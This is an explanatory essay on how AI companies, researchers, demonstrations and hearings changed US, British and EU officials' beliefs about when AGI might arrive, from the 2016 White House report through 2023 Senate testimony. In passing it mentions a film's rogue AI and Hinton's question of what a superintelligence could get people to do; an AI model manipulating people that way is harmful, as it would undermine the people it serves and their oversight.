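# How AI developers and researchers changed governments' beliefs about when AGI will arrive

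## What governments believed before 2023, and how a change of belief can be traced

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task at least as well as a person. Until recently, most governments saw it as a problem for later generations, if they considered it at all. Between 2022 and 2026, many officials in Washington, London and Brussels changed their minds and began to plan for it. AI companies, academics, forecasters and government testing teams all gave them evidence or arguments. Officials often had trouble telling the good evidence and arguments from the self-interested ones.

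The definition of AGI is disputed. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, lists several versions. One from 1997, written for a paper on international security, covers systems usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels of AGI in 2023 and put ChatGPT in the "Emerging" one. Others use an economic threshold, either $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. A system could earn $100 billion long before it could do nearly every cognitive task, so a predicted date for AGI means little without a definition.

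An AGI timeline is a person's or organisation's estimate of when AGI will arrive. It is most useful as a probability by a date, such as 30% by 2035, because "soon" is too vague to check. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. A channel is a route by which a message about AI progress reaches officials, and it consists of a messenger, a form and evidence. For example, a chief executive might describe an unreleased model to a minister in a private meeting, or a civil servant might find a published graph online.

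### The official view from 2016 to 2021

The clearest early statement of a government timeline is in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Obama White House published in October 2016. The Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, defined general AI much as above and wrote that nobody would achieve it "for at least decades". In a firmer covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called broad human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, or by 2036.

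The Council attributed the estimate to a consensus of private-sector experts and added that its own technology committee agreed. The White House had also held five public workshops that year and invited written comments, receiving 161. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compiled a selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Stephen Smith, writing for the main American association of AI researchers, told officials that most people in the field were sceptical about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in almost every field. Sven Koenig, writing for a computing society's AI group, said such systems were decades off and might never come. OpenAI, then less than a year old, sent a comment by the researcher Ian Goodfellow, which did not argue for a short timeline and placed the task of aligning AI with its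 users' values in "the very long term".

The Council's estimate had less support than its covering letter suggests. The Council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's "very unlikely" by 2036. If "very unlikely" means under 10%, a respondent who put even odds on 2040 and agreed with the letter would have to assign a probability of more than 40% to AGI arriving in the four years between. The Council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and gave more weight to the field's forecasting record. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 AGI forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put AGI within 20 years of the forecast, whenever it was made.

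Forecasting from a track record is reasonable, but it gives the same answer every year. Someone who relied on it alone would say "decades" in 2016, in 2022 and in the year before AGI arrived. Such a forecaster also needs a list of events that should change their forecast.

The Council seems to have seen this, because officials asked researchers what milestones to watch for. Some suggested a robot that could do the full range of household cleaning. Others suggested a single method that could do tasks that then required several, or transfer learning, where a model trained to translate English into Spanish could then translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Six years before ChatGPT, this White House council recommended that a federal subcommittee track the milestones and that industry tell the government when one was likely to be reached soon. The Council also noted that competition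 might make commercial labs more secretive and progress harder to monitor.

The Council wrote that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. President Obama took a similar line in an interview with *Wired*, as quoted by MIRI. He saw some prudence in watching for benchmarks of general intelligence, and supposed such intelligence might come into view over three decades, or five, "if ever".

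Other official advice from the period also treated AGI as distant. In January 2017 the JASON panel, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, distinguished AGI from AI built for particular tasks and found that progress in task-specific AI had not brought comparable progress towards AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the panel wrote that the military's partly autonomous weapons were "not even a small step" towards AGI.

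The main British text is the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). It conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but added in the same sentence that concern about AI safety was by no means confined to the fringes of the field. The strategy repeated the familiar joke that the promised breakthroughs had been "about 20 years away" since the 1950s, and put the government's first focus on systems that already existed. It also took what it called a firm stance that the possibility of AGI deserved to be taken seriously. Later, it said the government took seriously the long-term risk of AGI that is not aligned with human aims, and it gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating an assessment of that risk across government. The strategy gave no date for AGI's arrival, while the European Commission had been expecting it around 2050, according to its president's later account.

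### Three beliefs that get confused

Asking whether a government "took AGI seriously" mixes together officials' views about when AGI will come, how dangerous AI is, and what today's systems can do. The British strategy shows that these views can differ. In 2021 the British government thought the danger was worth staff time but stated no timeline for AGI. Someone else might expect AGI within three years and think it will be wonderful.

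These beliefs can also change one at a time. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, delivered its final report. One chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, said that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems able to produce text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". The commissioners had plainly changed their minds about what current systems could do, even before ChatGPT. But they still described AI's abilities as narrow and said that even the best systems lacked common sense. They gave no date for anything more general, and said only that forecasting AI is difficult.

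Opinions about the danger also differed. In 2017, two experts writing for Harvard's Belfer Center called general AI and superintelligence "a potentially existential threat to humanity" (The Washington Times, 2017), though they described the underlying hypotheses as speculative. Only months earlier, the White House had advised against letting such concerns drive policy.

Much of the evidence that governments changed their minds concerns only the danger of AI, not when AGI will arrive. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and that President Biden had recounted an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". Both remarks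 would have sounded strange from a head of government in 2016. But neither includes a date, as O'Shaughnessy reports them, so they don't show that either man had come to believe in short timelines.

### What counts as evidence of a changed belief

A speech is the weakest evidence of what a government believes, because it takes little effort, someone else has often drafted it, and the speaker has an audience to please. Recommendations from advisory bodies are only slightly stronger evidence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported. This was very different from "little impact on current policy", but the commission could recommend the program without having to pay for it.

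A citation is somewhat better evidence. If officials footnote a survey, an essay or a dataset, it reached the people drafting the document, but it may not have persuaded them. For example, the Council cited the 2040 survey in 2016 and then more or less set it aside.

Disclosed documents, such as minutes, emails, briefing papers and submissions, are the next kind of evidence. Most were not meant for the public, so they are less likely to have been written to shape public opinion. The White House published the comments it received in 2016, so anyone can see what companies and researchers told it that summer. Such documents are good evidence of what officials received, but much poorer evidence of what they thought of it.

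A participant's account can fill that gap, since only someone who was in the room can say that a particular argument was persuasive. Biden's recollection of the Oval Office discussion is a small example. But people misremember, and those who did the persuading like to remember succeeding. One could reasonably rank papers above recollections, and where the two conflict about a fact, the paper should usually take precedence. Participants' accounts rank higher here only because they can connect a message to a change of mind.

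Spending and laws are the strongest evidence of what a government believes, because they commit people to work on an issue when they would rather work on something else. The best example so far is the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a part of the annual defence act that took effect on 18 December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to set up a committee under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must meet at least every three months and draw up a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist now, including ones that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

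The section sets no date for AGI, provides no money, and expires at the end of 2027. Lawfare pointed out that it does not define AGI, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition instead. Congress left the timeline to the committee, which has to analyse forecasts "across multiple time horizons". A law can also reflect effective lobbying as well as changed belief, and ARI, an advocacy group, lists the section among its policy wins.

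Planning for AGI also doesn't require much confidence that it is coming. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, studied US-China rivalry in a world where AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether that will happen. A general who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at only 10% could still think a quarterly meeting worth holding. In 2016 the White House had thought, roughly, that the probability of AGI was low enough to ignore. Section 1535 supports the modest conclusion that by late 2025 Congress no longer thought so.

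### Private belief, and the problem of causes

Officials do not always say what they think. Shortly after the 2016 White House report came out, Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to its comparison of AI with advances in mobile computing. Hibbard suspected that the White House science staff knew better and had played AI down to avoid alarming the public. This was a guess, but the motive is plausible. Officials can also have reasons to exaggerate. A minister who wants a bigger budget, a summit or a tougher line on China has a reason to say that AGI is near.

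Wording can also change without any record of why. When Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* in July 2025, the bill called the proposed Pentagon body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The law that passed in December uses "Artificial Intelligence Futures" in the name instead, but still lists AGI among the committee's duties. Someone who compared only the names might conclude that Congress had become less interested in AGI. Congress also let the committee put part of its report in a classified annex, so the public may never see its frankest estimate.

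The cause of a change in belief is hard to establish. Sunak spoke of superintelligence after meeting company heads, who may have given him the idea, but by then he could also have tried ChatGPT or read the newspapers. A striking new model can alarm both the researcher who writes a warning and the minister who receives it, in which case the warning may have added very little. Officials also choose their visitors, and one who invites the head of an AI lab to explain AGI is probably partly persuaded already. Some of the change had also started earlier, as the British strategy and the US commission's report both show.

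The claim that a message changed an official's belief is stronger if the official says so, or if a number or unusual phrase from the message appears in a government text. It would be stronger still if similar officials who never received the message kept their earlier beliefs. Evidence that good is rare, so usually one can conclude only that the message probably contributed.

### Four questions for every case

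The same four questions apply to each channel: who spoke, what evidence they gave, which of the three beliefs changed and how strong the sign of that change is, and who had checked what they said. The last question requires distinguishing developer claims from independent analysis. A developer claim is a statement about present or future AI that comes from a company building it and that outsiders have not checked. Independent analysis is work on the same question by people who neither build frontier models nor profit from the answer. A developer claim may well be true, and developers often know things that nobody else does, but an official who relies on one is trusting a company with a stake in the answer.

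Judged by these questions, the 2016 estimate that AGI was at least decades away was not especially well supported. It came mostly from industry experts and academic researchers, whose evidence was professional opinion and a history of failed predictions. Policy barely changed, as intended. A committee of officials reviewed the Council's report and concurred, but no one had a measurement of progress towards AGI to check the estimate against. The Council's own footnotes cite a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years out had rarely beaten a coin flip. The estimate was about as unchecked as many of the shorter timelines that officials would hear later.

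## The release of ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was free to anyone with a web browser, so officials could try it at home without waiting for a briefing. OpenAI followed it with GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Within a few weeks of GPT-4's release, President Biden watched a chatbot write song lyrics in the Oval Office.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had described the underlying ability to Congress in 2021, but with far less effect than ChatGPT had. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of the public discussion around the launch, suggests this was because debates about AI had mostly been abstract and far from daily life, while ChatGPT gave people something to try. OpenAI had already shown the public an image generator, DALL·E, but more jobs depend on writing than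 on making pictures, and people find machine-written text harder to spot than machine-made images. Officials spend much of their day reading and writing documents, so they could judge ChatGPT against their own work.

### The Oval Office demonstration

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, brought the laptop. She described the session a year later in a *Wired* interview with Steven Levy, which Ben's Bites reproduced. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts and had joked about a lawsuit between Springsteen's home state, New Jersey, and Biden's, Delaware. Prabhakar had never heard of the case, and her team thought it would make a fun test.

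They first asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, and its answer began, "OK, kiddo". They then asked for a Supreme Court brief and got what Prabhakar called a very formal legal analysis. Next they had it write a song about the case in Springsteen's style, and they also generated an image of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's desk. Prabhakar remembered Biden saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." She then explained that such models are computer systems that people train on data and use to make "startlingly good statistical predictions".

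Diamond wrote in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report, that Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, also attended the meeting. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and Biden ended it by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority.

Accounts of the session differ on some details. Diamond dated it to early April, while Levy dated it to March. Diamond wrote that an aide typed the prompts, but Quartz later wrote that Biden had asked the first question himself. The White House disclosed little at the time. According to Business Insider, the press secretary said in May 2023 that she had not asked Biden what he asked the chatbot.

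Before a meeting with his science advisers on 4 April, a reporter asked Biden whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen. It could be," he answered, according to the official transcript, Biden (2023), *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*. If the demonstration had already happened, it had impressed him but left him unsure whether AI was dangerous.

### What aides say changed

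Prabhakar told Levy that the main change in that period was Biden's "sense of urgency". Diamond reported that senior officials had been meeting about AI two or three times a week since earlier in the spring, and that Biden's closest advisers now discussed it regularly at their Saturday strategy sessions. Staff were listing existing regulations that could cover AI and drafting executive orders. That summer, in *Adviser Calls For AI Safeguards*, O'Brien (2023) asked Prabhakar when the government would act. She gave no timeline beyond "fast", and said that this came directly from the top.

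The Biden administration's meetings on AI and the executive order he signed are much better evidence of changed belief than a speech would be. Biden's science council devoted two meetings to AI and his Cabinet discussed it at two of its own, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). His final review of the order, planned for 30 minutes, took 70, in a week when he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. The order, signed on 30 October 2023, required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

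The episode is weaker evidence that the demonstration itself had an effect. According to Diamond, West Wing staff had known for weeks before the Springsteen song that AI should be a top priority. They had probably reached that view after ChatGPT's release, and the session either persuaded the president or confirmed what he already thought.

Several insiders do credit the release. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, told Diamond that they would have answered very differently six months earlier, and spoke of a "wake-up call" inside the federal government. Reed gave a similar account after leaving office, on Sidecar's podcast *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*. He said that some national security staff had worried about AI beforehand, but "most of us didn't see it coming", and that most people in the industry had not expected it so quickly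 either.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher who had worked in the White House science office until the summer of 2022, told Diamond that ChatGPT served to "democratize the fear". In his account, the public came to share worries that specialists already had, and Congress and the White House then went into "high gear". He had left government before the release, so his view is that of an informed outsider. His account also suggests that politicians who were unmoved by the chatbot might still have responded to voters who were alarmed by it.

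### Other explanations for Washington's change

The Biden administration had been working on AI before November 2022. It had published a 73-page Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that October, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was finishing a framework for managing AI risks. In late March 2023 Prabhakar announced a resource centre that built on the NIST framework, AIP reported. In his remarks on 4 April, Biden cited the bill of rights and talked about privacy, bias and disinformation, comparing AI with social media, but did not mention AGI. Miller (2023) noted in *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* that the blueprint had no enforcement behind it, and people who had advised the White House told Diamond they had worried that AI was getting too little attention. ChatGPT seems to have changed the administration's concerns less than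 the effort it put into them.

Zients is another possible cause. He had a background in the technology sector and became chief of staff in February 2023, when ChatGPT was already quickly gaining users. One senior official called him an "accelerator". Nobody can cleanly separate his effect from ChatGPT's. A fast-moving chief of staff could explain why officials met three times a week rather than once a month, but would explain less well why they met about AI.

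Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity. "If he hadn't already been concerned" about AI, Reed said afterwards, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Hagy and Jones (2023) reported this under the headline *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, but Reed's words don't support calling the film a "key factor". It premiered on 12 July, months after the frequent meetings had begun, and Reed said that Biden was "impressed and alarmed" before he saw it. Fake images of himself and voice cloning that needed only three seconds of speech had alarmed him, among other things. The film may well have added to his worry about danger, but as fiction it wasn't evidence of what real systems could do.

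A survey of local politicians gives the nearest thing to a before-and-after test. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and to 504 a year later:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
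| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall impact to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The shift probably came through public channels, since few township supervisors can have met privately with the head of an AI company. Besides ChatGPT, newspapers were reporting heavily on rival chatbots and open letters by spring 2023, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. None of these questions was about when AGI would arrive. The closest was about local government's own workload, and across the two waves together, 57% thought their government was unlikely to face AI decisions in the next few years. On this evidence, local officials became much more worried about AI without necessarily thinking it was urgent.

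### Brussels and London

The European Union was two years into writing its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the risk of their use and set strict rules for high-risk ones. ChatGPT fits this scheme badly because the same general-purpose model can write a poem or screen job applicants. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that the risk-based approach was too limited to deal with it. In March 2023, Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* described rulemakers rethinking their approach, and mentioned that two German members of the European Parliament had given speeches drafted by ChatGPT. Sources told Reuters that month that the technology was complicating the talks (*As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules*, Inquirer, 2023).

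On 17 April twelve members of the Parliament, including the two leading its work on the Act, published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They wrote that progress was "faster and more unpredictable" than policymakers worldwide had anticipated. They promised rules within the Act for foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many purposes) and asked Biden and the Commission's president to call a global summit. That December, negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text with separate rules for general-purpose AI. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a study of AI rules in three jurisdictions, concludes that ChatGPT caught European policymakers "off-guard" and led to significant adjustments.

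General-purpose AI was already on the agenda in Brussels when ChatGPT was released. The Council of the EU, where national governments sit, adopted its own version of the Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. The Council's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), lists new provisions on general-purpose AI. Twenty-seven governments would not have negotiated a legal text in six days, and MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* confirms that member states were debating such systems before ChatGPT's release.

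ChatGPT's release probably changed what EU lawmakers were willing to do about general-purpose AI. The Council's version of the AI Act would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only through a later measure, after a consultation and an impact assessment. The final Act itself sets separate rules for them. Twelve of the negotiators had publicly promised such rules, citing recent progress in AI as their reason.

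The evidence that ChatGPT changed the British government's views is mostly circumstantial. In 2023 the government published a white paper on AI regulation and hosted an AI Safety Summit, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, began referring to superintelligence. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having had an influence. However, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in the proceedings of the UK Parliament (and of the US Congress) were still rising in 2020, and the British government had assigned staff to the long-term risks of AGI in 2021. Its views therefore had less far to shift, and it's harder to say how much of the shift was due to ChatGPT.

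### Why officials inferred speed from a demonstration

A demonstration lets viewers see what a system can do now without having to trust its maker. The Oval Office session did this fairly well because OpenAI did not choose the prompts, and it could hardly have prepared for a request to turn a dispute over the Delaware River into a Springsteen song. Most of what officials later heard from developers about unreleased models was much harder to check.

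A few prompts are better evidence of what a system can do at its best than of how reliable it is. Biden saw ChatGPT produce a convincing legal brief, but nobody could tell at a glance whether the law in it was right. Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act* (2023) recounts that, around the same time, a lawyer filed a court brief citing precedents ChatGPT had made up. Biden could not have learned from even a flawless brief what the next model could do or when AGI might arrive.

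Officials still concluded that AI was advancing quickly. The European lawmakers wrote "we are moving very fast", and Zients told Diamond that on AI "you've got to measure time in weeks". Their conclusion was defensible. Suppose an official in early 2022 thought slow and fast progress were equally likely, and saw a 10% chance of a chatbot this good by the end of the year if progress was slow and a 50% chance if it was fast. Once the chatbot appeared, the official should have raised the probability of fast progress from 50% to about 83%.

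The calculation only works for someone who already had an expectation. Many officials had not followed the field at all, so their surprise reflected their own inattention as much as AI's pace. Anyone who had read and believed the commission's 2021 report should have been less surprised and revised their beliefs less.

OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, but it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released either. Officials who took the gap between the two releases as the time needed to build a better model would have overestimated the speed of progress.

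AI researchers also brought their forecasts forward. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asking when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier the date had been 2060, and it had moved by only one year in the six years before that. The same researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116 that every occupation could be fully automated. Nobody has a good explanation for why two such similar questions produced such different dates, which suggests that the exact years deserve little weight.

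The shift towards earlier dates is more reliable than the dates themselves, since it appeared under both questions. But on 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, the average forecast moved only one year earlier, and 11 moved later. This may be partly because forecasters expected most of those tasks within a decade, which left less room for the forecasts to move earlier. Researchers in 2023 may also, like officials, have formed a general impression that AI was speeding up without revising their estimates for each task.

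In 2023, none of the officials quoted here said what year they expected AGI to arrive. "Weeks" was Zients's estimate of how quickly technology could overtake a policy, and the European lawmakers gave no dates. To move from "faster than we thought" to a specific date, the officials needed someone to tell them what was coming next, and the people building the next models knew the most about them. In May 2023, Biden dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of the leading AI companies.

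## Meetings and testimony by company heads and researchers

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials, including the commerce secretary and the national security adviser, met four company heads at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, and how to test those systems and protect them from attackers. Biden stopped by to tell the executives that they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them.

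The readout lists risks to safety, civil rights, privacy, jobs and national security. It doesn't mention AGI or when more powerful systems might arrive. That is only weak evidence that nobody raised the subject, because the host writes a readout for the public and can leave things out. A readout is better evidence of who attended and which topics the administration was happy to be seen discussing.

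Executives seem to have been franker on other occasions. Dunn (2026) writes in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman report that draws on dozens of interviews, that people from OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier visited the White House and warned that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks the models might pose. This account is second-hand at best, because it comes from what Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser, told the head of the civil service.

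Biden also heard from people outside the frontier developers who could give him a second opinion on what the companies had told him. On 20 June 2023 he met academics and campaigners in San Francisco, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in face recognition; and Tristan Harris, a critic of social media companies.

### Downing Street, 24 May 2023

De Zoete, who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, arranged for the British government to get the same briefing as the White House. In early 2023, Dunn reports, Altman met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and played him a convincing voice deepfake. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Cabinet Office minister that superintelligence carried huge risks. According to someone who was there, Hinton said that Donald Trump had sent a crowd to the US Capitol just by tweeting, and asked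 what a superintelligence could get people to do.

Sunak had already had at least one private lesson from a company head when Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came to Downing Street on 24 May. The official record, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), is a joint statement by Sunak and the three executives. It describes a discussion of risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". The White House published no similar phrase after its meeting twenty days earlier, which two of the same executives attended. The companies also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million to spend. Neither the joint statement nor the White House readout gives a timeline for AGI.

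Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave a fuller account in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). After some polite talk about the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to discuss the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to promise that the government could test their latest models before release, a promise the official statement doesn't mention.

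The dates conflict, because the declaration, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, became public on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two sources, speaking some twenty months later, may have merged two conversations. If the declaration had already worried Sunak, the meeting was partly a result of his concern and can't have been the only cause of it.

The promise itself is better documented, because Sunak announced it at a London technology conference in June. He said the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. He also explained his interest in safety by saying that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks. That statement is fairly good evidence that they influenced him, although he was talking about danger and gave no date for AGI.

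Officials had negotiated the wording of the promise but not what it meant in practice. They first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request after finding that they could run most of the tests they wanted through a chat window. TIME reports that officials preferred to keep the companies friendly rather than antagonise them and risk losing access. The task force, which later became the AI Safety Institute, needed developers' goodwill to do its job of checking what they said about their models.

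### Matt Clifford as go-between

Few ministers had time to follow AI research, so they relied heavily on people who could explain it to them. One was Matt Clifford, who ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people found technology start-ups. He advised Sunak on the task force and then represented him in preparations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He gave evidence to MPs a week after the summit, two days before he left the role.

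The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), records Clifford's reasoning. GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. He said that in 2024 OpenAI and its rivals would release models that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion. Bigger investments had so far produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a particular model would be able to do. He concluded that governments should test the new models before the public could use them.

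Clifford's starting figure was a rumour and his multiplier was an expectation about private companies' plans, so the MPs could not have checked either. But his conclusion doesn't depend much on the numbers. If spending had risen only fivefold, it would still have made sense to examine the next models before releasing them. Clifford also said the risk from existing models was relatively low. He argued from uncertainty about the next generation, so he didn't need to claim that AGI was close.

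Rishi Sunak's AI adviser had come closer to giving a timeline on television that June. *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, a report in The Irish Times, quotes him as saying that the models he expected in two years' time could help people make biological or cyber weapons that would "kill many humans". Asked about computers surpassing human intelligence, he conceded that two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum". He was therefore willing to discuss 2025 in public as an early possibility, though not as his best guess. The report fairly applied the two-year timeline to weapons, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that superhuman AI was two years off.

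Clifford has since become Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. Sunak also has a role at the company. Their later roles show how small the circle of people involved was, though not that either man was partial in 2023.

### The Senate hearings of 2023

Public hearings leave a much better record than private meetings. Witnesses before the Senate Judiciary Committee testify under oath, and the government prints what they say. Its subcommittee on technology, led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, heard five people in 2023 who had something to say about timing:

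| Witness | Date | What the witness said about timing | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 16 May | AGI "may take a long time"; later, more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away | None given |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | 16 May | AGI in "maybe" 50 years; machines that greatly improve themselves in 2 years or 20 | Current systems were unreliable and poor at planning |
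| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25 July | Serious help with biological attacks in 2 to 3 years; truly autonomous AI later, perhaps not by much | A company study, extrapolated |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | 25 July | Human-level AI in a few years or a few decades | ChatGPT's abilities and the recent trend |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | 25 July | Many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon" | Rapid progress and heavy investment |

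Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a software clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Hawley said the hearing couldn't have happened a year earlier because the technology had not yet reached the public. Altman then asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how this would work, he said licensing was meant for the approach to AGI and existing models didn't need it.

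O'Shaughnessy thought this answer was too convenient. He thought Altman won praise from both parties for being frank, but avoided hard questions about his company's actual products, such as those on privacy and copyright, by talking about systems it might never build. The transcript partly supports him. Altman said that a federal privacy law was beyond his expertise, and he had no detailed plan for paying musicians. But he also answered questions about elections and existing risks at some length, and it was Hirono who had asked about licensing.

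Marcus's figure of 50 years until AGI was a supposition ("maybe let's say") in an answer about jobs, and he gave no calculation to support it. He said AGI wasn't close, but he was at least as alarmed about AI as Altman and asked for safety reviews before any widespread release. A senator who accepted everything he said could have come away worried about AI but not about AGI.

Early in the hearing, Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of unemployment, which was Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare". Marcus said that Altman's worst fear was probably something else. Near the end, when Altman said that more capable systems might not be very far away, Blumenthal replied, "Having talked to you privately, I agree", and added that the danger "may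 be closer than a lot of people appreciate".

Altman had offered the hearing no evidence about timing, so something else persuaded Blumenthal. The private talks, which Blumenthal brought up himself, are an obvious possibility. But he also said he had sat through many classified briefings on AI as a member of the Armed Services Committee, and outsiders can't tell which influenced him more.

The other senators were mostly friendly. Richard Durbin couldn't remember big companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

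Thirteen senators attended that hearing. Only five attended the one on 25 July, when many were travelling, although its witnesses said far more about timing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing, also titled *Oversight of A.I* (2024), includes the most specific claim of the year, made by Amodei. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The study found that some of the necessary steps require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and that existing models could supply a few of those steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that if models kept improving as they had been, there was a substantial risk that they could supply all the missing pieces in two to three years.

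The finding about existing models is a developer's claim, though outside experts took part in the study. The forecast of two to three years goes further and is less certain, because a model can go from useless to mediocre quickly and then take a long time to become reliable. Amodei said that he had briefed several US officials and that all of them found the results disquieting, but his is the only account of their reactions here. His forecast was about weapons. He was vaguer about truly autonomous AI, saying that it would take more than two to three years but maybe not a lot more.

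Bengio, who had helped to invent modern AI methods and didn't run a company, told the senators that he and other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could take a few years or a few decades. He found a five-year timeline especially worrying because it would leave so little time to prepare. He attributed the change in their views to ChatGPT and similar systems. ChatGPT had also impressed the senators, so some of them might have come to expect human-level AI sooner even without his testimony.

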